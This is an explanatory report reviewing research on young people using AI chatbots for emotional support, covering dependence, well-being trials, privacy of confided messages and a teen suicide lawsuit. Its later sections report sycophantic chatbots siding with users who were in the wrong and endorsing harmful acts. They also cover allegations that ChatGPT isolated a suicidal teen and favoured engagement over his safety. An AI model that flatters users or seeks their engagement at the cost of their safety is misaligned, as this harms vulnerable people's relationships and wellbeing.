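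The two surveys agree about LGBTQ+ youth. *How Teens and Young People Use AI Tools for Learning* (Vilcarino, 2026) reports that 47% of Surgo Health's LGBTQ+ respondents had never used AI or were Anxious Skeptics, compared with 31% of the whole sample. The Rithm Project emphasises values in explaining this avoidance, while The Jed Foundation attributes it to stress and worries about safety and control. Both motives are plausible, and a teenager could have both.

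Surgo Health's other report covers young people who used AI for their mental health. The Jed Foundation describes them in its announcement as 12% of respondents who reported mental health struggles, but in another article as 12% of all respondents. Either way, the report's detailed figures are based on about 160 people at most.

Of those who used AI this way, 65% said they did so because they had no one they trusted to confide in. Many also said it helped them avoid burdening others. Both answers fit Lee's account closely and came from a separate sample, but they describe only people who used AI. If 65% of the struggling young people who didn't use it also had no one to confide in, a lack of confidants wouldn't predict AI use. A more useful result is that young people were two to three times as likely to have used AI for their mental health if their caregivers had not supported them when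 they asked for help, or if they didn't know they could get professional help.

In RAND's second survey, by contrast, respondents who had recently talked to a physician about their mental health were more likely to have asked a chatbot for advice too, with an adjusted odds ratio of 1.89, according to AJMC, the website of the *American Journal of Managed Care*. If 17% of the others had asked a chatbot, that ratio would put the figure for those who had talked to a physician at about 28%. They may have had more serious problems and looked for help wherever they could, including at hours when doctors weren't available. Still, the result suggests that having someone to talk to doesn't keep people from using chatbots, though it may keep them from depending on one.

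Whether a child turns to AI for support may depend as much on the problem as on the child. *Young people are turning to AI after online harm* (2026) reports on a survey by Thorn, a nonprofit that works against child sexual exploitation, in which 15% of children turned to AI after an online sexual interaction, compared with 7% after bullying or discomfort online. Even children with supportive parents may find it harder to tell them about a sexual experience than about an insult.

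### Whether homework help leads to dependence

Rajesh believes that perhaps millions of young people are drifting from using AI for schoolwork to using it for emotional support. "By the time you notice it, the habit is already there," he told The 74. His own example shows growing reliance, but only for coursework. He went from studying with Claude to getting personalised study guides, and then began to wonder whether he needed to go to class.

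None of the people quoted as saying that using AI for tasks drifts into emotional dependence has followed the same users over time, and the indirect evidence is mixed. If heavy task use regularly led to dependence, the most frequent users should be the most dependent, but in Surgo Health's survey they are not. The Jed Foundation's *JED Releases Preliminary Research on How Teens Are Using Artificial Intelligence* reports a similar mismatch in its school survey. High school students were more likely than middle school students to use AI overall, but middle school students were more likely to use it when sad, stressed or lonely. In RAND's two surveys, the share of young people who asked AI for help with low moods at least monthly stayed at about 8%. A widespread drift should have raised that share, although eight or nine months may have been too short to see a change.

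*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of more than a million ChatGPT conversations in which only 1.9% of messages were about relationships or personal reflection. This is weak evidence against a drift toward dependence, because a share of messages doesn't show how many people seek support or how much they rely on it. If a student sends 500 messages in a term and ten are about a breakup, those ten make up only 2% of the total.

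Their own experiment offers the best evidence that using AI for tasks affects relationships. They recruited 625 active ChatGPT users, 84.4% of whom used AI most often for productivity, and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. Those who stopped for fourteen days became less lonely than those who stopped for one, saw more people in person and spent more time socialising. In written answers, participants described asking other people for help they would otherwise have sought from AI.

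The effect on loneliness was small, with a coefficient of −0.10, or a tenth of a standard deviation if the researchers standardised the scale. The coefficient was −0.16 two weeks after participants resumed using AI. Zhao and colleagues recruited ChatGPT users rather than teenagers in particular, and they didn't test whether anyone went from using AI for tasks to confiding in it. But they assigned people at random, so they could show that AI use was a cause, which the Rithm survey could not.

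The experiment also suggests a different path from the one Rajesh describes. A student who asks a classmate about chemistry can mention a breakup afterwards. If ChatGPT answers all the chemistry questions, the student loses those chances to talk and may have fewer people to turn to when something goes wrong. Lee told the panel about another possibility. One of the project's youth fellows calls AI a "mask machine" because his generation passes its texts, direct messages and emails through it. Someone who never sends an unedited message may come to feel that friends know only the edited version, and feeling unable to be oneself is one of Lee's predictors of dependent use.

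### Missing support or a habit-forming product

Freeland Fisher concludes from the Rithm survey that adults who worry about young people and AI should find out whom those young people can turn to. She has spent ten years trying to get schools to collect this information, and says it "hasn't gone great". In her view, most schools spent more time last year on phone bans than on learning whom their students know and how comfortable they feel asking for help. Mentoring programmes invest in relationships but rarely have the money to measure them or make them last. Without information about students' relationships, she argues, adults can't tell which students are vulnerable, and they fall back on teaching each one to manage AI alone.

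She told The 74 that AI companions would be far less disruptive if the social fabric were sturdier. Spark & Stitch Institute similarly reports that the strongest protection against high-risk use was having relationships in which young people felt they mattered. This finding restates the same correlation in positive terms, so it isn't additional evidence.

Freeland Fisher also concedes that companies make "predatory design decisions" and says they should remain under scrutiny. That concession is worth taking seriously because a survey can identify a predictor only if it varies among respondents. If everyone in a town smoked twenty cigarettes a day, smoking would not predict who got lung cancer, and researchers might conclude that the disease was mostly genetic. Nearly all popular chatbots are warm, tireless and quick to agree. Those qualities could cause a great deal of dependent use without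 showing up in the Rithm survey, which would find only differences between users.

Chatbot design changes over time, and users notice. Nick Allen, the clinical psychologist on Lee's panel, recalled that when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, people wrote online that they had lost their best friend and that the new model wasn't as nice. Their social lives presumably hadn't changed that week, so they were attached to something about that particular product. Allen said his own chatbot tells him he has an endless supply of great ideas, which he found "very compelling". The Jed Foundation adds that AI systems have incentives to keep users engaged rather than refer them to someone who can help.

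The Rithm survey provides weak evidence of the same thing, since the people who talk to AI characters had the most high-risk use. Characters may encourage attachment, or they may attract people who want it.

There is much stronger evidence that a lack of support helps explain who becomes dependent on AI than that it helps explain how many people do. Two surveys with different questions found that people with little support or trust around them were more at risk, and bullying is hard to explain as a result of using AI. The number of people who become dependent could depend largely on how companies design their chatbots. The Rithm Project still lists the unmet needs that lead young people to AI among its open questions.

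Freeland Fisher's proposal could help show whether students without support take up chatbots or heavy users gradually lose touch with people, if schools asked the same students every year whom they could turn to and how they used AI. To measure the effect of design, researchers would also need companies to assign users at random to different versions of a chatbot and report the results.

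## What confiding in AI does to well-being and friendships

Researchers have followed adult chatbot users for up to two years, and have randomly assigned other adults to use AI or give it up. They found mostly small effects on well-being, and very few of the studies included anyone under 18. The Rithm survey linked feeling like a burden to greater reliance on AI, but only studies that follow users over time or randomly assign AI use can show whether that reliance leaves people better or worse off.

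### Three explanations for one correlation

*Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* covers 20,847 people, 10.3% of whom used generative AI every day. Daily users had 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression, so if 20 in 100 other adults had it, about 25 in 100 daily users would. The link was stronger among younger adults.

As with the Rithm survey, AI use may have caused the distress, the distress may have led people to AI, or something else, such as losing a job, may have caused both. The explanation could differ from person to person, and the first two could both be true of the same person.

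What a parent should do depends on which explanation is right. If AI causes the depression, cutting down should help. If the depression came first, taking the chatbot away might remove a comfort without easing the depression.

Repeated surveys of the same people can help show whether AI use came before a change in loneliness. Suppose two groups of girls are equally lonely in September, and only one group confides in a chatbot. If that group is lonelier than the other by June, the AI use came first. But some of those girls may have started confiding because their parents were separating, and the separation may have made them lonelier. An experiment avoids this problem by randomly assigning people to confide in a chatbot or not, so that separating parents are about equally common in both groups.

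| Explanation | What repeated surveys would find | What an experiment would find |
|---|---|---|
| AI use harms people | Among people who start out equally well, heavier users are worse off later | People who stop using AI feel better |
| Distress leads people to AI | Among people who start out using AI equally, the more distressed use it more later | Stopping makes little difference, or makes people feel worse |
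| Something else causes both | The link weakens once researchers account for that cause | Stopping makes little difference |

### Disclosure and well-being on Character.AI

Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) announced a study published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August. Yutong Zhang, Dora Zhao and their colleagues surveyed 1,131 American adults who had used Character.AI for more than a month and talked to at least three characters, which excluded people who tried it once and lost interest. Of those surveyed, 42% were aged 18 to 25, overlapping in age with the older half of the Rithm survey.

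The researchers measured well-being by averaging six ratings, which covered life satisfaction, good moods, bad moods, loneliness, support and belonging. They also asked how comfortable people were sharing personal thoughts with chatbots, how large a part chatbots played in their lives, and how many friends and relatives they could talk to about private matters.

People who used chatbots mainly for companionship had lower well-being than those who used them mainly for entertainment or productivity, or out of curiosity. The link between disclosure and well-being also differed between these groups. In the table, a positive number means that people who scored higher on the trait had higher well-being, and a negative number means they had lower well-being. Each number for companionship users is the sum of two of the study's coefficients.

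| | Mainly for companionship | Mainly for other reasons |
|---|---|---|
| More willing to disclose | −0.30 | +0.08 |
| More intense use | −0.01 | +0.30 |

Willingness to confide in chatbots was associated with lower well-being only among people who used them for companionship. Intense use was associated with higher well-being among everyone else but was unrelated to well-being among companionship users. The intensity scale includes feelings such as emotional connection to the chatbots, so contented users may score higher on it.

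The −0.30 figure depends on only about 130 people, the just under 12% of participants who named companionship as their main reason. When the researchers instead identified companionship from the words people used to describe their relationships with chatbots, about half the sample qualified, and the difference in disclosure was no longer statistically significant.

The study's figures do not support Stanford HAI's further claim that intense use went with poor well-being among people with small social networks. People with few confidants did have lower well-being and were more likely to use chatbots for companionship, but companionship use was no more strongly linked to low well-being among them than among people with many confidants. More intense use was linked to higher well-being, and the link was stronger for people with smaller networks (about 0.36 at one standard deviation below the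 average network size) than for people with larger ones (0.14 at one standard deviation above).

Participants also donated thousands of their conversations. Of the conversations with a high level of disclosure, 61% involved emotional distress and 18% involved suicidal thoughts. People who disclosed such things were probably unhappy beforehand, so the −0.30 is not good evidence that confiding harmed them. The survey also cannot rule out harm, because it was conducted at a single point in time.

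### Following the same people over time

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports on Character.AI users surveyed twice, about a year apart. The entry rules were the same as in the *Nature Human Behaviour* study, so many of the 1,182 people in the first round were probably in both studies. Only 439 took part again. Their average age was 29, and nobody was under 18. People who had been less happy at the start or had used chatbots less intensively were more likely to return. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but the correction can't fully make up for the missing 63%.

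The results give some support to Rajesh's idea that people drift into emotional use. Among participants who started at the same level of companionship and disclosure, those who used chatbots most intensively at the start used them more for companionship and disclosed more a year later. Among the 331 who still used chatbots, the number who described some kind of companionship rose from 173 to 217. But 108 people, a quarter of those who returned for the follow-up, had stopped using chatbots altogether. The participants were also adults on a service for talking to characters, so their starting point was different from that of someone asking ChatGPT for help with an essay.

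The paper's subtitle, *Sustained AI Companionship Predicts Lower Well-Being Through Lower Human Interaction*, makes the evidence on well-being sound stronger than it is. Chatbot use at the start had no significant direct link with well-being a year later. Zhang and colleagues found an indirect link. Heavy users tended to remain heavy users, and people who were heavy users in the second survey had lower well-being than their first answers would predict. But the second survey measured both chatbot use and that lower well-being, so some people may have turned to a chatbot because they had a terrible year.

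The same problem affects the part about human interaction, since the researchers asked about time spent with people only in the second survey. The associations are also very small. A person one standard deviation above average in intensity of use spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with people in person, and each additional standard deviation of that time was associated with about 0.14 standard deviations more well-being. Multiplying the two gives a drop in well-being of about 0.02 standard deviations, too small for anyone to notice in their own life.

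Other studies that followed people over time have had mixed results. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness study finds* covers research by Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn. They concluded that loneliness may lead people to seek company from chatbots and that this may deepen the loneliness over time, but they called their analyses exploratory. In one of those analyses, using chatbots more did not lead to a weaker sense of connection later. Breakups were not followed by more chatbot use either, which is surprising because young people often told the Rithm researchers that they had turned to AI because of a crisis in a relationship.

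A study led by Aalto University in Finland looked at users of AI companions over two years. According to HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, companions gave comfort in the short term but could later pull people away from important relationships. Part of the study was a quasi-experiment based on social media. A quasi-experiment compares people who took up something with similar people who did not, without assigning anyone to either group, so its conclusions depend on how similar the groups were. Aledavood, one of the researchers, says on Aalto University's site that the effects depend heavily on context.

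*Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* surveyed students in three rounds and found both helpful and harmful effects. Students who felt supported by a chatbot were less lonely in the next round, but they were also more anxious about dealing with people, and that anxiety predicted more loneliness. Students who began with good support from people got more of the benefit and less of the harm. If that result holds elsewhere, the Rithm survey's Private Processors would probably benefit less and be harmed more, since they rely on AI partly because they rarely have someone to turn to.

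For teenagers, the most relevant result suggests that distress comes before dependence on AI. Nagata, Hur and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, describe a study of Chinese adolescents in which anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health. Wanting to escape their feelings and connect with someone helped explain the link. Nagata and colleagues call the evidence from studies that follow adolescents over time "especially limited", so a second study could easily change this conclusion.

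An experiment with 284 American children aged 11 to 15 and their parents fits the same explanation. In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) showed them two conversations in which a chatbot helps a student whose group has ignored her ideas. In one, the chatbot talks like a friend and promises always to be there, while in the other it is kind but points out that AI has no feelings. More children preferred the friendlier chatbot, and those who did had worse relationships with family and peers and more stress and anxiety than the others. They had only read a transcript, so this chatbot could not have caused their troubles. But 94% had used a chatbot before, and that might have contributed.

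### Experiments with general chatbots and companions

Zhang and colleagues note that several studies, including one by De Freitas and colleagues, have found that AI companions can ease loneliness and make people feel heard. Even an hour of relief matters to someone who is miserable, but longer trials have generally found that these benefits do not add up to greater well-being over longer periods.

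In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 adults aged 18 to 72 (average age 34) to either chat with Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Replika had no significant overall effect on participants' loneliness, social health or relationships. But with only about 90 people in each group, the trial could have missed a small effect in either direction.

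*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) found that people who wanted company more at the outset tended to see Replika as more humanlike, and that those who did so reported a greater impact on their relationships with friends and family. The impact score counted helpful and harmful effects alike, so someone who said Replika had greatly improved their friendships would score the same as someone who said it had greatly damaged them. Four weeks later, people were more likely to have kept up the word games than the chatbot. That weakens the claim that companions are addictive by nature, at least for adults whom a researcher has told to use one. People who seek out a companion for themselves may respond differently.

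The largest of these trials, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), came from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and employed four of the paper's eleven authors. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each participant to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal conversations, impersonal conversations or conversations about anything they liked. A typical personal prompt asked ChatGPT for help reflecting on what the person was most grateful for. The participants' average age was 40.

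Participants who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended up lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more emotionally. This does not prove that heavy use was harmful, because Fang and colleagues let participants choose how long to spend, and their averages ranged from one minute a day to nearly 28. They adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but someone whose month was going badly may have talked to ChatGPT for longer because of it.

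The comparison between kinds of conversation is more useful here because the researchers did assign those. People who had personal conversations were slightly lonelier after four weeks than those who talked about anything they liked, with a coefficient of 0.03. They were also less emotionally dependent on the chatbot (−0.06), the opposite of what one might expect if confiding creates dependence. Both differences are tiny, and they come from a model that adjusts for daily time, which the assignments changed. People with the expressive voice spent 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text. People who chat by text for ten minutes may therefore differ from those who chat by voice for ten minutes, so adjusting for time can bring back some of the bias that random assignment removes.

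Loneliness fell slightly across the whole trial, and so did time with other people. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so there was no comparison group without it. Holidays or a change of season could have caused both declines.

Giving up AI assistants for two weeks reduced loneliness by a tenth of a standard deviation in the trial by Zhao and colleagues. With an effect that size, a randomly chosen person who gave up AI would be less lonely than a randomly chosen person who didn't about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if stopping had no effect. Giving up AI had no significant effect on mood or overall well-being. People with older ChatGPT accounts benefited more, but the number of minutes they had been spending on it each day made no difference.

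Even the small effect calls for caution. The researchers planned the trial to detect effects three times as large. Participants knew which group they were in, and some may have expected a break from AI to do them good. By the end, 26% of the people who had stopped for one day had dropped out, compared with 14% of those who had stopped for two weeks. And since participants mostly used AI for tasks, the result is weak evidence of how a lonely 15-year-old would fare if she lost the chatbot she confides in, since she might call a friend instead or have nobody to call.

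### Chatbots built to treat distress

The evidence is better for chatbots designed specifically to help with mental health. In an early trial, college students used Woebot, which takes people through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, such as questioning an unhelpful thought. After two weeks, their depression had fallen by about 0.44 standard deviations more than that of students who had only received information. Anxiety did not differ significantly between the groups, according to *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*.

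The American Academy of Pediatrics, the professional body for children's doctors in the United States, cites a review of such trials in its advice on teenagers and AI. In that review, Feng, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, brought together 31 randomised trials with 29,637 participants and were able to combine the results of 26. These are the differences between chatbot users and control groups, in standard deviations:

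| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Mental distress overall | −0.35 |
| Depression | −0.43 |
| Stress | −0.41 |
| Anxiety | −0.37 |
| Negative feelings | −0.27 |

A difference of 0.35 means that a randomly chosen chatbot user would be less distressed than a randomly chosen member of the control group about 60% of the time. That is a worthwhile benefit from something inexpensive and available at all hours. The chatbots did less for positive feelings and for people's confidence in their own abilities.

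The advice describes the people in the review as aged 15 to 39, but Feng and colleagues included any trial in which either the average age or more than half of the participants fell within that range. A trial of people with an average age of 35 would count, though a school counsellor could learn almost nothing from it about 15-year-olds.

The results can't be assumed to apply to ChatGPT, because the review included only chatbots designed to relieve distress or encourage healthy behaviour. The most reliable results came from chatbots that choose from prewritten replies, which a psychologist can check in advance. Generative chatbots, which compose each reply, showed promise, but their overall effect was inconclusive. The search for trials ended in January 2025. Some control groups were only waiting for help, so almost any attention might have looked effective by comparison.

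Another review, *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, found nearly the same benefit for depression (−0.40) but none for anxiety (−0.03). The reviews probably differ on anxiety because they included different trials. The benefit for depression is therefore safer to rely on.

A direct test would compare a therapeutic chatbot with a general one. In a pilot of this kind, *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or neither. With about 60 people in each group, a trial can reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation, larger than any in the review by Feng and colleagues. Showing that one chatbot works better than the other would probably take several hundred people.

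The American Academy of Pediatrics notes that in RAND's first survey, 92.7% of young people who had asked chatbots for advice found it somewhat or very helpful. But people ask for help when they feel worst, and many would have felt better a day or two later whatever they did. Without a control group, that improvement can be mistaken for an effect of the chatbot. The academy concludes that there isn't enough evidence to say definitively whether generative chatbots help young people's mental health.

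### Whether AI replaces friends or leads back to them

A teenager who tells ChatGPT about a fight may do so instead of talking to a friend, or to prepare for that conversation. The evidence that AI replaces people is stronger, though most of it comes from adults using AI for tasks.

In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, people who gave up AI had more in-person contact with others, by 0.18 standard deviations, and felt more supported. The increase in the time they spent socialising was not significant on average, but it grew over the two weeks. In written answers, 42% said their social lives had improved and another 42% noticed little or no change. About 8% mentioned turning to people instead of AI, for example by asking a relative for a recipe. Their total working time did not change.

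Such requests matter little in themselves, but they can lead to more personal conversations, as a chemistry question to a classmate can. AI can also affect the conversations people still have with each other. A 2026 study by Ibrahim and colleagues, which Zhao and colleagues cite, found that flattering AI made talking to people feel more effortful and less satisfying over time.

No one yet knows how much human contact AI replaces across a whole population. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of research on chatbots as companions, treats displacement as documented in some groups of users but not yet measured as a causal effect in the population. Common Sense Media found that most teenagers who use AI companions still spend more time with friends than with the companions, so any effect on the average teenager is probably modest so far, though it could be large for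 a few.

The evidence that AI helps people prepare for difficult conversations is mostly self-reported. In the Rithm survey, many people who had vented to AI wrote that they were more ready to talk to others afterwards, and 18% of the teenagers surveyed by Robb and Mann had practised conversation with an AI companion. Neither survey measured whether the conversations took place or went any better. Feeling ready could even replace talking, since someone who has already vented to AI about a quarrel may no longer see a reason to call the other person.

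The effect of confiding in AI may depend on how the chatbot is designed. In both conversations that Kim and colleagues wrote for their experiment, the chatbot encourages the student to tell her group how she felt, and she decides to try the next day. A chatbot that regularly encourages users to talk to other people is quite different from one that offers itself as the person to talk to. Elle Liemandt, a student interviewed by the Center for the Developing Adolescent, built an app called AskElle.ai to give teenagers relationship advice and help them connect with other people. She said her generation wants to be together in person but needs the skills.

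This would not be hard to test. Researchers could recruit teenagers who have just fallen out with a friend, assign some to use a chatbot to plan what to say to the friend and others to plan it alone, and ask both friends a week later whether they had made up. They would need to ask both because a chatbot might leave the teenager who used it pleased with how she had handled things while her friend was still hurt.

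There is also little evidence that confiding in AI leads people to professional help. RAND found that young people who had talked to a doctor about their mental health were more likely to have asked a chatbot too, but it did not establish which they did first. The study of vocational students recommends that colleges present AI as a way to prepare for seeking help, but says this still needs testing.

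Adults and teenagers may differ most in what they lose when they skip a conversation. Thao Ha, a psychologist at Arizona State University, told the Center for the Developing Adolescent panel that over 20 years of research, her team had filmed teenage couples discussing subjects such as jealousy. Some couples denied being jealous, some argued, and some talked it through. Through many small exchanges like these, she said, teenagers build "a menu of how you respond" that they carry through life. In her data, how they learned to handle conflict, boundaries and intimacy predicted the quality of their later relationships and their mental health.

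Ha's research is about couples rather than chatbots, so the idea that AI interferes with this learning is an inference from it. It is a serious one, though, and none of the trials with adults could have tested it, because a 40-year-old who gives up ChatGPT for two weeks already knows how to apologise to a friend. If a 14-year-old takes every quarrel to a chatbot and never learns how, the harm may not appear until she is 25, and a study would have to follow her for a decade to find it.

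## What can go wrong when a young person confides in a chatbot

The young people Hopelab interviewed worried that a friend might judge them, repeat a secret or tire of listening. A chatbot removes most of these risks, so they have good reason to feel safer confiding in one. But doing so carries other risks that are harder to notice during the conversation. Strangers may read the messages later, and the chatbot may give bad advice that is pleasant to hear.

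### Where a confided message goes

Suppose a 16-year-old girl tells ChatGPT that she thinks she is gay and that her parents must not find out. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) requires her to have a parent's permission to use ChatGPT. The company stores her message, along with details such as the time and her IP address, until she deletes the conversation or her account. It then removes the message within 30 days, though it can keep it longer for security, safety or legal reasons. Deletion also doesn't remove text that the company has already separated from her account to improve its models. Deleting the conversation therefore hides it from anyone who picks up her phone, but may not remove every copy.

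OpenAI can use conversations to train later versions of ChatGPT. When a teenager links an account to a parent's, this use is on by default, according to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*. While the accounts are linked, only the parent can turn it off, and the parent may not know that the teenager has shared anything private. The teenager could use a temporary chat instead, which OpenAI doesn't use for training, though it may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes.

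People may read her message too. Cox (2026) reported in 404 Media's *Inside 'Project Lily'* that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real conversations, sometimes whole ones, and rate ChatGPT's replies. The contractors don't see usernames. OpenAI tries to strip out personal information first, but has acknowledged that sensitive details can get through.

Reviewers can also see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, as Constantin (2026) notes in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*. The summary sometimes shows what the person has used ChatGPT for and where they may live. OpenAI warns that its filter for personal details can miss uncommon ones, so a best friend's unusual nickname might not be removed.

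OpenAI says its staff or contractors may read users' messages to investigate abuse or a security incident, to help with a support request or a fault, to handle legal matters, and to improve its models if the user hasn't opted out. It also asks users not to enter "sensitive information that you would not want reviewed or used", which would rule out most of what a teenager might confide in ChatGPT.

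Other AI companies have practices similar to OpenAI's. Constantin says that Anthropic, which makes Claude, uses human review for users who switch the setting on, and that Google tells Gemini users that people review some saved chats.

A contractor who doesn't know the girl's name is a much smaller threat to her than a classmate would be. The stronger complaint is that she probably didn't know a contractor could read her conversations. Someone who works with the prompts told Cox that users wouldn't imagine a contractor analysing their conversations. Two users have since filed a proposed class action accusing OpenAI of misleading them about their privacy, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*.

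Advertising is less of a concern for minors. OpenAI says in *Ads in ChatGPT* that it shows no ads to accounts it identifies as belonging to people under 18, and none near conversations about mental health. It identifies minors by their stated age and by a model that estimates age from signs such as when people use ChatGPT and what they discuss. A 16-year-old whom the model misclassifies as an adult could therefore see ads. People aged 18 to 24 on the Free and Go plans could also see them, and those ages make up more than half of the range the Rithm survey covered. Advertisers don't receive the conversations, but OpenAI can use past chats to choose ads if a user has ad personalisation and memory on.

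Linking accounts doesn't let parents read a teenager's conversations, and OpenAI won't give them a transcript if they ask. Parents may get an alert if trained reviewers find signs of disordered eating or a serious concern about self-harm or, in some cases, violence. The alert describes the type of concern without quoting the conversation. The girl's message about being gay would not meet any of those conditions. If she added that she was thinking of hurting herself, a reviewer might read the conversation and her parents might hear that she was in danger. Alerting them could save her life, but it could also lead to questions at home that she isn't ready to answer.

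Finally, OpenAI shares conversations with government authorities when the law requires it, and may also share them to protect someone's safety or when it decides that a user has broken its terms. A subpoena, a legal order to hand over evidence, can require the company to keep a conversation that the user has deleted. If another company bought OpenAI, the conversations could pass to the new owner.

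| Who might find out | If she tells a friend | If she tells ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Classmates | If the friend talks or shares a screenshot | If someone gets into her phone or account |
| Her parents | If the friend or another parent tells them | Through her phone; an alert might reveal a serious danger, but not what she wrote |
| Strangers | Only if the secret spreads widely | Reviewers, who don't see her username |
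| Police or a court | If the friend testifies or hands over messages | If OpenAI hands over the stored conversation |

Most teenagers with a secret worry about classmates and parents finding out, and ChatGPT protects them from that better than a friend would, as long as nobody else opens their phone. Confiding in ChatGPT becomes riskier when the secret could interest the authorities, such as a crime or a relative's immigration status, because OpenAI would have a word-for-word record of a conversation that a friend might remember only vaguely.

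### Advice that takes the user's side

The contractors who read ChatGPT conversations are also meant to help make the chatbot less sycophantic, according to the internal documents Cox saw. Sycophancy comes partly from how developers train chatbots. They typically show people pairs of replies and ask which is better. A second program learns to predict those choices and scores new replies, and the developers adjust the chatbot so that its replies score higher. If people prefer replies that agree with them, this process rewards agreement.

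Even a slight preference among raters can have a large effect on a chatbot's replies. Suppose a boy has insulted a friend and asks whether he was wrong. The raters, who don't include the friend, see two equally well-written replies. One takes the boy's side and the other suggests he apologise, and 55 out of 100 raters prefer the first. The scoring program will learn to score agreement a little higher. A chatbot trained only to get the highest score would agree with him almost every time, rather than 55% of the time. Developers also train for other goals, which weakens the effect.

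Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, point out that developers have little commercial reason to make chatbots less sycophantic, since agreement brings users back. In the finished study, published under the same title in *Science* in 2026, they tested 11 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and models from the Claude, Gemini and Llama 3 families, and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

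One of their tests used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, but on average the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. Reddit voters also hear only one side and may be too harsh, but they are unlikely to have been wrong half the time.

Another test used 6,560 statements about harmful acts, including deception and self-harm. When the models clearly approved or disapproved of the act, they endorsed it 47% of the time. The typical model took a clear position on only 1,432 of the statements, and 47% of those is about 673, or a tenth of the total. But these figures leave out replies in which a chatbot helps with a plan without objecting, which may seem like approval.

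Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments to test whether an AI's agreement changes what people do about a quarrel. In each, they randomly assigned participants to receive an AI reply that took their side or one that did not.

| Participants | What they did | Drop in willingness to repair the quarrel |
|---|---|---|
| 804 | Imagined being in a quarrel and read a warm or neutral reply | 28% |
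| 801 | Did the same, but were told that a person or an AI had written the reply | 21% |
| 800 | Discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot | 10% |

The third experiment is the most realistic and found the smallest effect. After one eight-turn conversation, people whose chatbot agreed with them were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends on a seven-point scale, and felt about one point more certain that they were in the right.

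The participants in these experiments were 38 years old on average, and the researchers measured what participants intended to do, not what they did. The researchers also compared two chatbots with each other. The less agreeable one may have persuaded some people to apologise, so the results don't show whether talking to a flattering chatbot is worse than keeping a quarrel to oneself.

Participants were about equally affected whether they thought a person or an AI had written the reply, which suggests that reminding a teenager "it's only a computer" would not help much. A cooler tone made no significant difference either. But the effect was stronger among people who thought the adviser was objective. Some of Hopelab's participants went to a chatbot because they wanted a neutral third party, so they may be especially easy to mislead.

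Users can't easily tell from how a conversation feels whether a chatbot is flattering them. Participants rated the flattering replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. An analysis in the 2025 version of the study suggests users could check whether a reply mentions the other person or how that person might see things, which the flattering replies were less likely to do.

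Models such as GPT-4o are now out of date, so the 49% figure doesn't apply to the chatbots of late 2026. OpenAI is evidently trying to reduce sycophancy, and newer models may be better. But as long as people prefer agreement and developers train on those preferences, training will keep pushing models toward sycophancy.

Confiding in a chatbot may do more harm at 14 than at 38. Neugnot-Cerioli (2026), who consulted specialists in child development for *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI*, argues that teenagers learn about other people partly by misjudging them. A boy expects his joke to get a laugh, sees that it hurt his friend, and adjusts. If he describes the joke to a chatbot and it tells him the joke was funny, he may not learn from the mistake. No experiment has yet shown this, but it fits Ha's research on how teenagers learn to handle conflict. Fear of being judged is a common reason for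 choosing a chatbot over a friend, but after a quarrel the friend's judgement may be the most useful part of the conversation.

### When the conversation turns to suicide

A suicidal teenager needs someone to notice the danger and act. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in the spring of 2025 after talking to ChatGPT about his suicidal thoughts. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI on 26 August. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they allege that ChatGPT isolated him from the people he loved and became his "suicide coach". Fortune (2025) reported that they also allege OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them, because the company put engagement ahead of his safety.

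OpenAI first offered its sympathies and said it was reviewing the complaint. In November it replied in court that ChatGPT had not caused his death. The company said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot he'd had suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025).

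Both accounts could be partly true. A chatbot can suggest getting help 100 times and still give dangerous replies in between. How much the number means also depends on how long the conversations were, since 100 suggestions in 300 messages would be very different from 100 in 30,000. The repetition should also have been a warning, because a friend who had urged him to get help even ten times would probably have told his parents.

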